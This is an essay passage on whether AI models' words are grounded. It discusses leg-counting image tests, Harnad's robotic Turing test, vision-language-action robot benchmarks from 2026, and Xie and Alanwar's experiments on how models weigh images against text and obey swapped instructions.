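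Even the errors that come from a prior are poor evidence that a model's words have no connection to things. To answer "two" when asked how many legs "this animal" has, the model must have recognised a bird in the picture. It has connected the picture to its knowledge of birds, which is part of what Marconi calls referential competence, but has failed to apply "leg" and "three" to this particular bird. Fluent readers make a similar mistake when they miss a misprint because they know how the word is spelled.

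Correct answers are easier to interpret. A model can't get "three" from what people usually write about peacocks, and guessing among four options would be right only a quarter of the time. The main remaining worry is that a later model could train on collections like the one Vo and colleagues published in 2025 and learn that an animal in a test tends to have one leg too many. With that new prior, it could give the right answer for a five-legged dog without counting.

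Pairs of pictures protect well against this, because a model that always adds a leg to its count will get the ordinary dog wrong. The fairest score would count a pair only if the model got both pictures right, so a model that always gave the usual number, or always added one to it, would score zero. The averages that Alzahrani and colleagues report imply that their 16 models got both pictures right in between 41% and 49.5% of pairs.

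## Words turned into robot actions

A model that counts the legs correctly in both pictures of a pair has applied "leg" to what the pictures show, but its answer is only another word. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a December 2025 comment on Floridi and colleagues' paper, Harnad argues that grounding requires a system to be able to act on the things its words name, and that taking in images of those things and naming them is not enough.

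Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. T2 is the usual written test. In T3, a robot has to match a person both in conversation and in how it deals with the things it talks about. He accepts that language models pass T2, but calls this "cheating" because, as Floridi and colleagues also argue, they rely on people's grounding.

He thinks people acquire the feature detectors he described in 1990 by trial and error, as when someone learning to gather edible berries picks some and finds out which are inedible. After learning perhaps as few as 1,000 words this way, he thinks, people could learn the rest from definitions. The definitions can come from an ungrounded source, such as a language model, because only the learner needs to have grounded the words in them.

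### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes the first Gemini Robotics model as a version of Gemini 2.0 with physical actions as a new form of output. OpenVLA-OFT, an open model that Xie and Alanwar tested, works roughly like this:

1. The model receives pictures from two cameras, the instruction, and readings of the arm's current position.
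2. It processes them together and outputs the next eight movements. Each movement is a short list of numbers, such as how far to shift the hand in each direction, how far to turn it, and whether to close the gripper.
3. The robot makes these movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Developers commonly train such models on demonstrations. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the stove", and at one moment the demonstrator moved the robot's hand 2 cm to the left, while the model would move it 1 cm to the right. Training adjusts the model to reduce the 3 cm difference. One set that Xie and Alanwar used has 428 demonstrations, which supply 52,042 such moments. The adjustment depends only on the movement, not on whether the model found the right direction from the word "stove" or from the layout of the objects.

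### What robots did in November 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. Another model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of trials, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99% if there were 25 trials, or about 95% to 97% if there were 1,000.

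Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, two of these tasks on which an earlier model scored 0%.

General language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with a head camera and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, then attempted the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

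量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on tests that the robotics company XDOF ran with real two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra had about twice the average success rate that GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

| Model | Task | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a planning model | Picking car parts in order | Not disclosed | 96% |
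| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | 100 | 61% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 tasks with real robot arms | 480 | 41% |

The 61% is an average of very uneven results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. Together, all the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

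These failures are weak evidence about whether the models know what "dish" refers to. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 93 at locating the thing a phrase describes in a picture, compared with about 96 for people. The hard part is presumably grasping the dish. How much of the grasping the model has to control depends on the set-up. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the controls ranged from direct motor commands to much more abstract ones.

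Success is also hard to interpret, because a robot facing a table with one dish on it and an open dishwasher could do the right thing without using the instruction. The melody and the number to add, by contrast, changed from scene to scene, so a model had to use what it was told.

### Weighing a picture against a sentence

Xie and Alanwar studied what models do when words and images conflict. They borrowed a method from research on human perception, which has found that people combine sight and touch by giving more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time.

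An ideal observer gives each cue a weight proportional to one over its variance, where the variance is the average squared error. Suppose a picture seems to show a marker at 0.50 on a ruler, with a typical error of 0.05, and a sentence puts it at 0.60, with a typical error of 0.10. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.01, so one over the variance is 400 for the picture and 100 for the sentence. The picture gets a weight of 400/500, or 0.8, and the sentence gets 0.2. The best estimate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52. Its typical error is √(1/500), or about 0.045, which is smaller than either cue's error. If blurring the picture raises its error to 0.20, its weight falls to 0.2 and the best estimate moves to 0.58.

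The researchers gave six vision-language models this kind of task, with six levels of blur and six levels of vagueness in the sentence. They first measured each model's errors with one cue at a time, then calculated the weights an ideal observer with the same errors would use. A slope of 1 means that a model's weights change as much as the ideal observer's when a cue's reliability changes, and a slope of 0 means they don't change at all.

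The one-over-variance rule doesn't quite fit these sentences, though, because "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out 0.7 completely and gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.58. So Xie and Alanwar also calculated an ideal that treats every position in the stated interval as equally likely.

| Model | Slope, one-over-variance ideal | Slope, interval ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
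| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models shifted towards the more reliable cue, but by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount on the stricter standard. Removing the prompt's instruction to combine the two sources raised Phi-4-multimodal's slope from 0.11 to 0.29.

Averages like these can look the same whether a model combines the picture and the sentence or picks one of them each time. If the picture shows 0.50 and the midpoint of the sentence's interval is 0.60, a model that gives the picture a weight of 0.3 will answer 0.57 every time. A model that copies the sentence's midpoint seven times in ten and reads the picture the other three will also average 0.57. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval, so the models may often have been choosing one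 cue instead of weighing both.

A second experiment used recoloured photographs, such as one of a purple banana. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. Alzahrani and colleagues found that naming the subject had almost no effect when models counted legs, so the word may affect answers about colour a little more than leg counts.

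### Swapping the instruction

The third experiment used OpenVLA-OFT to control a simulated robot arm in 21,350 episodes. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. In another, each target object came with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout also identified the task.

Xie and Alanwar started each episode from the usual layout for one task but gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They recorded which task the robot completed first, and repeated the test with π0.5, a robot model from a different family.

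| Model | Only words identify the task: did what the words said | Layout does too: did what the words said | Layout does too: did the layout's usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0% | 97–100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 30% |

The 97% and 0% for OpenVLA-OFT come from separate copies, each trained on one set of tasks. A single copy trained on all the tasks scored 98% and 0%, so the gap isn't due to using separate copies.

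When only the words identified the task, replacing them with gibberish or removing them cut OpenVLA-OFT's success at the instructed task to 10–13%. The robot generally did one default task instead, such as turning on the stove. A robot that always did the same one of the ten tasks would do the instructed one about 10% of the time, so the remaining successes were mostly coincidence.

This probably happened because words and layout always agreed in the second set of training demonstrations. A model could copy those demonstrations perfectly using only the layout, so training didn't require it to use the words. Ahmed and colleagues' proof about images follows the same logic, with the roles reversed.

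But a model can keep using a cue it doesn't need, as π0.5 did. Both the words and the layout affected its actions, and when they conflicted, it completed neither task 42% of the time. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to how the two models were trained, though they can't tell from their experiment which part of the training was responsible.

They also tried to make a model ignore its instructions. They trained one copy on demonstrations with a small square in the corner of the picture, whose colour identified the task, so the model could have learned to rely on the square instead of the words. It still obeyed swapped instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a copy trained without the square. Xie and Alanwar think the model ignored the square because it had already learned to use instructions. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slow to name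 the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The experiment doesn't confirm that redundancy in the training data causes a model to ignore words, but the square covered less than 2% of the picture, and a more conspicuous cue might have worked.

An ordinary test would have missed all this. On tasks where the layout gives the answer, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97–100% of the time even when the instruction is gibberish, but a test that uses only matching instructions would make it look as if the model understood them. Removing the instruction can reveal the problem, but if the model then fails, the reason may only be that a blank instruction is unfamiliar. A swapped instruction is familiar and the scene stays the same, so if the robot changes what it does, the words must be responsible.

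Even obeying a swapped instruction is a fairly modest achievement when there are only ten instructions, because the model could treat each one as a switch that starts one of ten routines. It did just as well with paraphrases, so it wasn't relying on exact wording, but it might have been relying on a single distinctive word in each sentence. A harder test would train a robot to put a cup on a shelf and a plate on a tray, then ask it to put the cup on the tray. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which robot models failed to follow instructions with new meanings in a familiar layout. At the Mercedes plants, the equivalent of a swap would be to leave the bins as they are and ask for the brackets in a different order.

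### What Harnad would still ask for

None of these robots would satisfy Harnad. T3 requires a robot to deal with things as well as a person does, and these robots can't reliably load a dishwasher. His account also suggests a less demanding requirement, learning roughly 1,000 words directly. But a model trained on demonstrations has copied someone's movements and may never have found out by trial and error which things are bowls. The practice episodes in Artificial Analysis' test are closer to what he describes, since a model can try something, see the result and write down what to change. But the model learned the word "dish" from text and pictures before it began practicing, and the practice probably teaches it more about moving than about dishes.

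It isn't obvious that the order in which a model learns words and actions should matter. Suppose a model learned its words from text first, and later controlled a robot that handled cups and laundry as well as a person. That robot could pass T3, and Harnad would then have to either accept that its words were grounded or add a requirement about how it learned them. He could reply that no robot will pass T3 that way, because he thinks grounding has to be built "from the sensorimotor ground up". Recent progress makes that prediction less likely to hold. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every model built specifically to control robots.

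The requirement to act is also harder to defend than the requirement to perceive. Someone paralysed from birth who can see and speak surely means cups by "cup", although she has never handled one. Harnad could count looking at a cup or asking for one as acting on it, but then a vision-language model that marks the cup in a photograph would come close to meeting the requirement.

Coelho Mollo and Millière would not require a robot, because their conditions concern what information an internal state carries and why training preserved it, and a text-only model can meet them. But swapped instructions still provide useful evidence about whether a robot model meets those conditions. When only the words identified the task, internal states that tracked which object the instruction named helped OpenVLA-OFT match the demonstrations, so training would have favored keeping them. When the layout also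 identified the task, those states made no difference to the match, so that training gave them no new function, however well the arm moved. The model's words might still refer because of its earlier training on text and images, but learning to control the arm would not have contributed to that.
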